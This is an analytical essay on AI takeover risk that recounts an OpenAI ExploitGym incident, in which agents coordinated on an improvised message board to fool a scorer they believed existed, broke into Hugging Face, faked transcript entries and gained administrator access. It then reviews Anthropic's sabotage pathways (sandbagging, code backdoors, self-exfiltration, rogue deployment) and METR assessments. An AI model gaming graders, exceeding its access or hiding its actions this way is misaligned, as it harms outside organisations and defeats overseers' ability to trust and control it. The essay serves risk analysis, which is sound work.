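OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. Each agent received a program with a known flaw and had to use it to extract a secret string, called a flag. Some tasks are impossible because the flaw doesn't give access to the flag. The ExploitGym paper puts the share of impossible tasks at 30% to 40%, and OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model.

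From 7 July, OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work, some with budgets large enough to run for days. About 95% of those that later joined the attack ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. Nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability.

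The agents had no direct internet access, but they all downloaded software from the same internal store, where they could see traces of one another's requests. On the evening of 8 July, an agent calling itself PHASEONE10841 decided its task was impossible and used the store to post a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

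The board began with correlated behaviour, as agents running the same model hit the same kind of dead end and looked for a way out in the same place. Some had started another message board five hours earlier that PHASEONE10841 didn't know about. According to OpenAI, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among the 198 that no model had solved, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Most of the tens of thousands of agents never joined in.

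Within hours, the agents on the board worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They could have submitted these flags for full marks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject any flag they hadn't obtained through the intended flaw. OpenAI had not installed such a check, but most of what the agents did next, including the attack on Hugging Face, was an attempt to get past the one they believed existed.

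### Coordinators and volunteers

About ten hours after the board opened, a new agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget. PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of notes, and the new agent took over the research. It had other agents explore three ways to fool the scorer: replacing the program they were supposed to hack with an easier one, altering the record of their work, and tampering with the scorer itself. While active, it sent roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board, and the agents that accepted them often passed part of the work on. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that originated with this agent.

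The coordinator had no formal authority, so the system depended on agents agreeing to help. The agents developed rules for sharing equipment that let an agent own a job, ask others to hold off or veto a plan. In one case, a file a team needed had disappeared, and the agent that owned it wasn't answering. A teammate looked up how the group had handled a similar problem, announced a countdown, waited for objections and then uploaded its own copy. The owner later thanked it. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, several agents began signing important messages cryptographically.

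Some jobs needed volunteers who were willing to fail their own task. For example, an agent couldn't normally learn how the scorer worked, because its run ended when it submitted an answer. It could leave behind a script that would send information to the board during scoring, but the script might spoil the agent's own result, and the agent would no longer be running when the information arrived. After many failed attempts, a dozen or so agents helped one volunteer prepare a script that sent back the beginning of the command used to run the scorer, which an agent working alone could not have learned.

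Recruiters looked for agents that had little budget left or had already seen a calculated flag, which the group thought would disqualify them. In the earlier model of a system deciding whether to join a takeover, a system with less to lose will join at a lower chance of success. An agent that believes it has already failed has almost nothing to lose, so even a small chance of helping the others is worth taking.

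Agents with more to lose were less willing to take risks. The agent that invented the reporting script deleted its own copy minutes before submitting, because it thought the risk to its task was too high. Another agent promised to run a destructive experiment, then tried to delay it by two hours. That agent appears to have gone ahead after a recruiter told it that its score was already lost and that the result would save hundreds of others.

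This makes the volunteers an imperfect guide to how a misaligned model would behave in a takeover. An agent that cares only about its current task can take risks freely once that task is hopeless, but a model with longer-term aims would usually still have something to lose by getting caught.

### Why nearly every active agent joined the attack

The Hugging Face attack started as a side project on 9 July, when an agent called PHASEONE10841 noticed a restricted dataset on the site that might contain useful records of other agents' attempts, and asked whether anyone had a login. The next day, another agent, 38148c, found working credentials that people had left exposed on the internet. Early on 11 July, 38148c uploaded a malicious dataset that made a Hugging Face server disclose private data. Another agent confirmed that the method worked and posted it, and hundreds of agents stopped their other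 work to take part.

That afternoon, an agent called JAN183411 ran its own commands on Hugging Face's servers. It then became one of several coordinators that divided the attack into jobs. OpenAI reports that in under 13 hours the agents went from running code in one place to having administrator access across several clusters of machines. They also downloaded four private code repositories.

Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack quickly joined it, though some may have done so only briefly. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing more than one reason per agent.

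| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to its task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared equipment or credentials | 66 |
| General exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| A way to reset the program it had to hack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators had no time to check these classifications closely, but the difference between 97 and 25 is probably too large to be the result of classification errors. Most of the agents joined for their own reasons, and few were following orders. What the other agents were doing also influenced them, much as it influences the officers in Singh's account of coups. One agent noted that the attack was outside its task, then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

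Their interests were also unusually easy to reconcile. Every agent was trying to find out how the scorer worked, and one agent's discovery would help all of them equally. Unlike the members of the vending machine cartel, these agents had nothing to gain by betraying each other. AIs that took over a country would have to agree on what to do with it, which could be much harder.

The agents rarely held back for ethical reasons. One recognized that the activity was malicious and took no part. Another kept using stolen credentials but decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. When an agent asked the board whether it could email a researcher from a hacked account to request some data, 38148c vetoed the idea as social engineering, although it had found the way into Hugging Face.

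No agent alerted a human, and in about 1,300 transcripts Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered it. This counts against the hope that AIs would report one another's plots, although some agents noted that they had no obvious way to contact a person, and OpenAI had not offered them any reward for doing so.

### Wasted effort and a sudden stop

The agents' planning was much less impressive than their hacking. They never tested their belief about the scorer by submitting a calculated flag, although the reporting scripts might have shown them the result. By 13 July they had found no general way to fool the scorer they imagined. They had built easier versions of many target programs, but never got the system to load one in place of the original. Wijk and colleagues say it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted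 them.

The main coordinator complained of too many duplicate efforts. Agents invented personal mailboxes at least twice, and the first mailbox never received a message. One agent announced a risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for vetoes and went ahead when none arrived. Another asked everyone to hold off, then found its files overwritten and suspected a colleague of being reckless or malicious. An agent volunteered to crash its own environment to see whether it would restart, and the others never heard from it again. Other agents made confident but wrong predictions about when the next wave of restarts would come.

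At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once. All 11 agents that the analysis identified as the attack's most important coordinators had stopped by early that day. The investigators think an outside process probably ended the runs, but they don't know which one. Activity on the board fell sharply, and Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

It is unclear whether the group depended on its leaders, because so many ordinary members disappeared at the same time that the effects of the two losses can't be separated. The attack had also revealed little about the scorer, so the agents had less reason to continue. Some work continued after changes of leadership, as when PHASEONE10841 handed over its notes. New coordinators also emerged on 13 July, and one helped introduce the signed messages.

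### What the investigators could not check

Wijk and his colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had the contents of the main message board and transcripts covering a little over 90% of the activity on it, including the agents' private reasoning, so they could read the reasons agents gave for joining. But OpenAI had withdrawn the research model after the incident, so the team couldn't question it or rerun it under different conditions to test whether an agent would have joined without the other agents' encouragement.

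The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to search the transcripts and write more than a thousand pages of analysis. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. They also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about, so they may have made the group look better organised than it was. The investigators found no sign that Sol had lied to them, but weren't confident they would have noticed.

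The basic facts are better supported than claims about motive or how well the group functioned, because the messages still exist and Hugging Face observed the intrusion from its own side. OpenAI also set the dates the investigation covered, added one of the seven questions, and removed some details to protect its intellectual property. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that METR's need for good relations with AI companies affected some of their editorial decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

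About 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. The fakes the investigators found were small, obvious tests. The agents developed this technique to fool the scorer and seldom thought about human readers, but it altered the records people would use to work out what had happened.

### The warnings OpenAI missed, and 19 July

The agents made little effort to hide from people, yet OpenAI failed to notice the attack for more than a week. According to OpenAI, agents in training had been leaving notes for one another in the software store since May. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the store as an improvised message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. In early July, the agents' heavy use knocked the store offline,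 and investigators found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the store, which erased the messages, and restarted the tests on 7 July, but the agents had a new message board running the next day.

Critics of the argument from reach say that people would probably notice signs of a joint plan. People did notice signs of this one, but they treated them as a technical fault and repaired the store without changing the model or the impossible tasks that had led agents there. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken in, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a worried customer to ask whether its own data was safe.

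Two further incidents on 19 July led OpenAI to realise what had happened. In one, agents used a recently published software flaw to take full control of the machine they were running on, then moved into connected systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they eventually gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure. In the other, agents in a separate test used key material and code that earlier agents had left in the store to make themselves administrators. They took control of a cluster and created connections that may have exposed a small part of OpenAI's internal systems to the internet. An alert about unusual activity that day led investigators to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July. OpenAI later said, in an account that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in his newsletter in November, that five agents had built on other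 agents' work that day to change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code.

The agents that found the keys ran on a different model from the agents behind the attack and, as 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* points out, had taken no part in it. They inherited the earlier group's access without joining its plan or needing to know there was one. Retiring a model therefore doesn't necessarily remove the access it has gained, although a conspiracy would also need the model's successors to share its aims.

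OpenAI acted quickly once it understood the problem. It began shutting down the ExploitGym tests on 20 July and reported by 23 July that it had stopped all work with that family of research models, though it found one more version still running on 29 July. The Pentagon, by contrast, took about seven months to replace Claude. OpenAI could act within days because only a few of its own staff used the research model, and nobody depended on the agents even though they had gained a lot of access.

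### Whether it was halfway to a takeover

Cotra's verdict has attracted the most attention. In Cotra (2026), *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she wrote that the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". People who repeat the remark often leave out her starting point, which was the misbehaviour that researchers knew about six months earlier, when a single agent might edit a test so that it would pass. She wasn't giving a probability, and she had in mind a takeover that begins inside an AI company.

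In an explanation she added on 30 August, Cotra listed what had changed: the number of agents, how well they cooperated, how ambitious and long-term their aims were, and how much they deceived. She thinks another jump of the same size could lead agents to try hard to maintain a hidden rogue deployment inside the company, and she expects them to be capable of it within six months. They could then recruit newer models, weaken the company's monitoring and gradually gain control of its work. By the time governments and armies relied on the company's AI, the agents might be able to seize power.

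The comparison is reasonable for cooperation, which improved enormously, but less convincing for ambition. An agent that wants a better score on its test has no evident reason to govern anything, and a group that seldom thought about hiding from people is far from one that could do so for years. Cotra acknowledges that these agents weren't trying very hard to be sneaky. She thinks they easily could have been if they had been trying to fool people instead of the scorer, but nobody has tested that.

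OpenAI regards the attack as an outlier caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. It reports that models can be over 100 times less likely to attack its infrastructure in the same test when they run with the instructions and software that its customers use. That is a strong reason not to assume that similar plots are under way in ordinary ChatGPT use. It is less reassuring about Cotra's scenario, which starts with research models inside the company, where those protections were missing. OpenAI also found that cheating, searching for weaknesses in the environment and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had all increased during the model's training, partly because successful shortcuts earned rewards.

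Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, which studies the capabilities and motives of AI agents, was more worried about cheating in tests unrelated to hacking. In Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026), he compares it to learning that a student cheats in every class, not just computer class.

Other accounts put more weight on the people and systems around the models. The title of IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) states this view, and the June alert supports it. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (2026) stresses that tools, permissions, network routes and monitoring mattered as well as the model. In July, Willison (2026) shared a commentary in which Martin Alderson asked whether the affair might be a very bad marketing stunt and observed that Hugging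 Face is unusually exposed to attack because it runs so much untrusted code. Later reports make a stunt unlikely, but his point about Hugging Face still holds, and a bank or a ministry might have been harder to break into.

Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, argues that the incident tested whether people could use AI to defend themselves against rogue AI, and that the defense fell short. The test was hardly fair, because OpenAI had focused its AI monitoring of models' reasoning on other kinds of work. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

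The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in The Peak's *The tech world is getting nervous about AI safety*, wrote that the public evidence is consistent with agents having set up lasting rogue deployments inside OpenAI after 12 July. That is true, because the independent investigation stopped at 13 July, but the evidence does not show that agents did so. OpenAI has since removed the agents' administrator accounts and rebuilt the affected systems.

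### What numbers added, and what deployment did not

The attack shows that many copies of a model can coordinate explicitly without a human organiser. This weakens one of the main objections to the argument from reach, and is relevant to any laboratory's argument that plans would spread slowly between instances. Copies of one model may have an advantage in coordinating. The investigators noticed that agents often understood messages that seemed far too short to make sense, perhaps because they shared a model and similar tasks. But OpenAI had also trained the research model to collaborate, and had accidentally rewarded it for using improvised channels, so other models might be worse at coordinating.

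Large numbers helped because one agent's success became everyone's. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of 700 agents has only a 1% chance of finding a way past some obstacle. If they work independently and share what they find, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.99^700, or about 99.9%.

The same arithmetic applies to getting caught. If each agent has a 1% chance of doing something that makes people investigate, detection is just as close to certain. Having many agents therefore helps most when the group needs only one success and can survive many mistakes. That was true of breaking into Hugging Face, but a plan to take power might fail after one serious mistake.

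The agents all worked for one company, in one research environment, so their access didn't come from wide deployment. They could make contact because OpenAI had connected them all to the same store. Copies of a model at a bank, a software firm and a ministry may have nothing comparable. A shared store isn't strictly necessary, since the agents eventually exchanged files through outside websites, but by then they already had evidence of one another.

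They reached Hugging Face by finding exposed passwords and previously unknown software flaws, which took considerable skill. This resembles the older argument, in which a capable AI gets its own access, more than the argument from reach. Their hacking was also far better than their strategy, so the incident doesn't support the idea that numbers can make up for poor planning.

### The Binance theft: people with a plan and somebody else's AI

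In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The Record reported in November that the FBI blamed North Korea. Futurism reported the same month that Binance's investigation found the thieves had prepared for months. They held sham job interviews, and at some point they hijacked an AI tool.

The AI tool belonged to Binance, not to the attacker. The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that this was the only new thing about the theft, and that the other steps needed no AI.

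The Binance theft is better evidence of the value of deployment than the OpenAI case. In the theft, people exploited access that Binance had already given its AI, while the agents in the OpenAI case broke into systems they had not been given access to. An AI tool inside a financial company can be useful to a thief because of its access, whether or not it is especially intelligent. Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to give a system only the access it needs would apply to such a tool even if its own aims were harmless.

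The loss was more than four times the $1.4 billion that Stix and colleagues use as the threshold for a national-level event. But the theft is evidence only that a larger footprint allows greater harm. People chose the target, deceived the victims and decided when to act. The tool's position helped whoever controlled it, and the tool itself gained nothing from the theft.

A misaligned model in the same position would itself be the tool, so it wouldn't have to hijack one. It would still have to do the rest of the thieves' work, including months of deceiving people, or find people willing to do it. The OpenAI agents never attempted that kind of deception, and the one time an agent proposed something similar, they voted it down.

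## How laboratories and evaluators assess the risk

Anthropic has to judge whether its models have enough access and ability to help bring about a catastrophe. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for managing severe risks, it expects to publish its reasoning every three to six months. METR has reviewed some of that reasoning and has also run its own assessment of four companies. Both organisations ask roughly the question on which Karnofsky and his critics disagree, but they ask it about particular models and have some knowledge of those models' permissions.

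### From access to catastrophe

The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) focuses on Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model. It describes sabotage as a risk that arises when powerful organisations, such as AI developers and governments, use a model heavily, perhaps to write much of their critical code. The model could then use that access to manipulate decisions or plant security flaws. It might do this because it persistently pursues dangerous goals, because it adopts such goals in certain situations, or because it makes an innocent mistake in a job where mistakes do serious harm.

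Anthropic is looking for acts that make a later catastrophe more likely without being catastrophic themselves. For example, a model could falsify experiments on a safety measure, and the company might then trust that measure to contain a more dangerous successor. Anthropic gives priority to sabotage that could raise the chance of a global catastrophe by at least half, say from 4% to 6%.

Anthropic considers such sabotage very unlikely if models can't reliably do complex technical work and people closely review whatever they produce. It considers sabotage highly plausible if models routinely do important technical work with as little supervision as a senior engineer gets. Anthropic expects models about as able as its own research scientists to get that kind of trust, so it accepts that a model with human-level ability could be extremely dangerous in a position of trust. This is weaker than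 the replacement claim, because the model's sabotage only sets up a later catastrophe, which may require a more capable model.

Anthropic rated the risk from Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". It argued that its training methods were unlikely to produce a model that consistently pursued dangerous goals, that its tests had found no such goals, and that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide them. It also thought the model could not get far without being caught, because it had too little ability to reason in secret or carry out complex long-term plans. Anthropic was less sure about "context-dependent" misalignment, in which a model takes on a dangerous goal only in a few unusual situations.

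### Eight pathways

Anthropic describes eight pathways by which sabotage could lead towards catastrophe. It rates most of them by how often the model would have to misbehave (frequency) and how difficult the hardest single act would be (complexity). It also rates how much reassurance it takes from the model's apparent lack of inclination to do such things.

| Pathway | What the model would do | Frequency | Complexity | Reassurance from lack of inclination |
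|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuse sandbagging | Deliberately do safety research a little badly, again and again | High | Low | Strong |
| Targeted sabotage of safety research | Reverse the results of a few important experiments | Low | High | Moderate |
| Code backdoors | Leave security holes for later models to find | Low | High | Moderate |
| Poisoned training data | Give later models its own aims | Moderate | Moderate | Strong |
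| Self-exfiltration | Copy its weights to an outside server and run there | Low | High | Moderate |
| Rogue internal deployment | Keep an unmonitored copy running inside Anthropic | Moderate | High | Moderate |
| Sabotage at other AI developers | Any of the above, at another company | Varied | Varied | Moderate |
| Sabotage of government decisions | Slant what officials read | High | Moderate | Strong |

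Under these ratings, a model could do great damage with a few very clever acts or with a great many ordinary ones. This fits the discount claim, because a model with more opportunities needs less skill for each.

But a model that has to misbehave thousands of times, in unrelated jobs, needs the same aim in all of them, and Anthropic thinks its tests would have revealed an aim that consistent. It therefore counts a model's lack of inclination to misbehave as strong reassurance against the pathways that involve easier acts. For the pathways that involve harder acts, Anthropic relies more on the model making a mistake. It says that a handful of clear sabotage attempts could lead it to remove a model from important work, modify it heavily or watch it much more closely.

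Anthropic is surprisingly unworried about self-exfiltration, given how much Karnofsky and Bostrom emphasize AIs escaping. It thinks an escaped Opus 4.6 might run out of money or crash, and would find it harder to cause a catastrophe than a model on most of the other pathways. Catching the model trying to escape might even reduce risk by more than a successful escape would increase it. If that is right, a model that stays where it is deployed is more dangerous than an equally capable one that escapes, which supports the idea that a model's position matters.

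However, Anthropic worries about only a few positions. Six of the eight pathways run through Anthropic itself, one through other AI developers and one through governments. None runs through a bank, a power company or an ordinary software firm. Anthropic claims that these pathways and similar ones cover the vast majority of the relevant risk. If so, the 10,000 payment agents would add very little to the risk of takeover, and the number of firms that use a model would be a poor measure of its danger.

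### Sabotaging a government's decisions

The government pathway is the closest of the eight to the argument from reach. Anthropic imagines a model that shapes the information and ideas reaching important decision-makers to push the government towards actions that extend the model's access or otherwise serve its interests. Anthropic thinks governments account for a large majority of the risk that remains once AI developers are set aside, and it is most concerned about governments that use its models extremely widely.

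Anthropic rates the frequency as high because the model would have to choose what to show officials and their advisers across many interactions. It rates the complexity as moderate because the model would need some strategy and would have to avoid being obvious, but no single briefing would require brilliance.

In an invented example, a ministry's model drafts 5,000 briefings a year, and changing a policy takes 500 briefings slanted the same way. A model that turned dangerous in one context out of a hundred would slant about 50, quite possibly in different directions, while a model with a single consistent aim could slant as many as it needed. Anthropic therefore considers the lack of a consistent aim largely sufficient to rule out this pathway. It had also run a few "very lightweight" tests, which gave it no reason to expect its models to behave very differently in government work.

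Anthropic finds it hard to rule out one exception, a hidden trigger that an adversary plants during training. Such a trigger could give every copy of the model in the ministry the same aim at once, without any messages between them. Anthropic knows of no successful attack of this kind and thinks one unlikely to work, but it can't see enough of how governments use its models to test for triggers in realistic conditions.

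Anthropic also takes moderate reassurance from the limits on what governments let its models do. It believes governments typically give the models less to do than Anthropic does, because legislatures and other high-level bodies adopt new technology slowly and AI doesn't yet have a reputation for being highly reliable. This describes most governments reasonably well, but the reassurance depends on officials' habits, which can change even if the models don't improve. In 2026 Claude was ranking targets for American officers, and one Pentagon official was turning away staff whose work hadn't been through AI. Neither case shows a model steering policy, but both suggest that access can widen quickly in places where it matters.

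Slanting briefings doesn't require assigning different roles to different instances, because each one repeats the same kind of act. Copies that merely share an inclination could therefore have a large effect. However, they would gain influence over decisions rather than control of the government, and ministers could still reject advice that led to bad results.

### Whether a plan could spread unnoticed

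In its main argument about coordination, Anthropic considers a single Claude Code session that becomes misaligned because of something it encounters. That session is very unlikely to have enough access to cause a catastrophe by itself, so it has to recruit others. It must pass on either the text that changed its behaviour or a plan for what different instances should do and what signals they should watch for. It can do this by editing code, sending internal messages or asking users to post something online. All of these are in plain text, and employees or automated systems monitor them.

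Anthropic argues that if a large piece of such information reached hundreds of instances over a few days, at least one person would probably come across it. Most routes to catastrophe would take at least a few days to become irreversible, so the company would probably have time to stop the spread. The first attempt to pass on a plan might also fail or cause noticeably erratic behaviour.

Five months later, about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged messages for days before anyone at the company understood what was happening. Similar activity may have lasted much longer. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, say it began in May, as OpenAI does, and that large waves of activity appeared online from June. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, add that OpenAI agents had used an old wiki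 to communicate despite restrictions.

Anthropic made its argument only for deployments with safeguards similar to its own, and was thinking mostly of employees who use Claude during their own work and can see what it is doing. The OpenAI case doesn't directly refute that argument, because OpenAI's monitoring was different and a very large number of its agents were taking a hacking test.

Even so, the incident weakens parts of the argument that don't depend on the company. Anthropic expects somebody to see the unusual information and realise that it matters, but OpenAI's staff saw an improvised message board in June and treated it as a technical fault. Anthropic also pictures a complex plan spreading from one instance to others, whereas the OpenAI agents began with only a request for help with a hard task, which looks far less alarming than instructions for a conspiracy.

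Anthropic's assumption about time held up better. The agents broke into another company within days, but they were nowhere near causing an irreversible catastrophe when OpenAI found out.

The argument covers only explicit coordination. Copies that slant briefings because they share an inclination don't need to communicate, so there would be no plan to intercept. Anthropic addresses that possibility with its evidence that the inclination doesn't exist. It might now add to that evidence the August tests in which copies shut down their rivals.

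### Why the assessment concentrates on Anthropic's own offices

Anthropic expects a substantial fraction of the catastrophic risk from sabotage to come from its own use of its models. Models used inside the company tend to get the most powerful affordances first, have large amounts of computing power within reach, and are more likely to encounter questions about their own survival. Sabotage there could also do the most to change the future course of AI.

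Anthropic said in February that it had no monitoring aimed at sabotage for outside customers, beyond the ordinary channels for users and researchers to report problems. Its assessment of outside use therefore relies more on tests of the model and on the expectation that customers would notice clumsy or inexplicable actions.

Two months later, Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview, which it used heavily in its own work but offered to only a small set of customers. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) dropped the pathways through governments and other AI developers because so few outsiders had the model. It still rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". Mythos Preview was much more capable than Opus 4.6, particularly at hacking, and worked with more autonomy. It had the opportunity to take most of the actions on the remaining six pathways, so Anthropic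 could no longer rule out any of them on the basis of limited affordances alone.

Mythos Preview had far fewer outside users than Opus 4.6, but Anthropic estimated that it posed a higher risk. If Anthropic was right, ability and deep access in one important place can outweigh much wider deployment elsewhere. We can't tell from this comparison how much ability and access each contributed, because Mythos Preview was both more capable and more autonomous inside the company.

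### From very low to low

Anthropic rated the risk "very low" from its first assessment of this kind, a pilot report on Claude Opus 4, until the August edition of its *Risk Report* (2026) raised the rating to "low". In the pilot report, Anthropic (2025) was already more confident about harms that require long, reliable effort than about single acts. The August edition covers Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2 as they stood in mid-July, and replaces "sabotage" with "misalignment in high-stakes settings".

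Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) attributes the higher rating to recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic had disclosed three of its own on 30 July and later found a fourth. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines all four. In each, Claude was taking a hacking test built by an outside partner. Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but the system was misconfigured, and Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems.

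These incidents are weak evidence of motive, because Claude had been told that nothing it attacked was real. They are better evidence of ability, since the systems it broke into belonged to organisations that had no part in the test. The fourth incident happened in January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6, but Anthropic didn't identify it until August, so the February assessment couldn't take it into account.

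Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This suggests that such behaviour is rare, at least in the tests, training runs and other records that Anthropic searched. The search also shows that a company can check months of a model's past work if it becomes suspicious.

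Anthropic still considered catastrophic harm from outside use unlikely compared with harm from its own use, and somewhat likely to be mitigated, so the increase to "low" is not a finding that wide deployment had become dangerous. The central claim in its new argument is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine oversight without leaving evidence. Much of the rest of the argument depends on this claim, because seeing no dangerous behaviour is reassuring only if the model couldn't have hidden it.

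Meanwhile, Anthropic was depending more on its models. In February it said that no critical part of its research commonly ran without frequent human participation and review. It therefore estimated that deliberately poor work by Claude was unlikely to make any one experiment or safeguard take more than four times as long. By October, critics were citing a figure that Claude "leads" 26% of AI development tasks. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes the figure in a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin. Amodei replied that this and several other items were ordinary business. The figure alone doesn't show how closely people check Claude's work, but if they check it less than they did in February, the estimate needs revising.

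### METR's study of rogue deployments

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, released in May 2026, covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and shared private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a confidential report for each company, agreed with each on what it could disclose, and then published its overall findings.

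METR organised the evidence into means (the harmful actions that agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed despite the safeguards). It then asked whether agents inside these companies could start a rogue deployment and keep it going against security measures of varying strength.

METR concluded that AI agents in February and March plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. It expected this to change substantially within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. In July, agents organised themselves on a scale that few people had expected, but they had no apparent way to survive when their runs ended. These events fit both METR's finding and its forecast fairly well.

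METR's wording is relevant to the dispute about reach. The agents at these companies plausibly already had the opportunity for a small attempt, but they lacked the means for a larger one. More access might have helped them somewhat, though METR's conclusion gives no reason to think it would have made up for their limited ability to defend what they had started.

The companies had some influence over the process. Any of them could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its information, and METR left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. But the companies had no right to approve the final report, and METR stands by its conclusions. The companies are also unlikely to have wanted the finding that their own agents could plausibly go rogue.

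METR also didn't ask about indirect ways of losing control, such as gradual disempowerment. Critch's automated companies could take over the whole economy without any rogue deployment, because people know about the agents and pay for them. And because METR studied agents inside AI developers, its finding doesn't show how much power a model might gain from jobs in banks and ministries.

### Low risk because of limited ability

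METR staff later reviewed Anthropic's new rating in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and did not think its report came close to ruling out misalignment with confidence.

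The review was fairly light and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

Assessments that call the risk low because the models have limited ability are evidence against the strongest version of the claim, that wide deployment can fully make up for limited ability. If it could, limited ability would be a poor reason to call the risk low, since Anthropic's models had many business customers by July and some had been used in important government roles. The test isn't clean, because Model 2 had no outside customers and governments were still restricting what AI could do. No model has ever been deployed as widely as Karnofsky or Christiano imagines, so no one has been able to assess one.

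A model can also fall short of superhuman ability without being "limited". The models that METR considered may have lacked the patience, judgement and secrecy of a competent human conspirator. Claudius, Vendo and the OpenAI agents all made mistakes that such a person would probably have avoided. So the review gives some reason to believe that reach can't make up for poor planning. The replacement claim is that reach would be enough for a planner as good as a capable person, and the review leaves that question open.

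Limited ability should also protect against some pathways better than others. Anthropic rates secret self-exfiltration as highly complex, so limited ability is a good reason not to worry much about it. It is less reassuring about government decisions, where Anthropic thinks moderate skill would be enough and relies mainly on the model having no consistent goal of misbehaving. Anyone who doubts the evidence about the model's goals, as Jurkovic and colleagues do, has to rely more on governments limiting its access. Wider deployment in government could raise the risk even if the models became no more capable.

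In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) separately examined AI that speeds up research, with much more access to Anthropic's private data. It agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.
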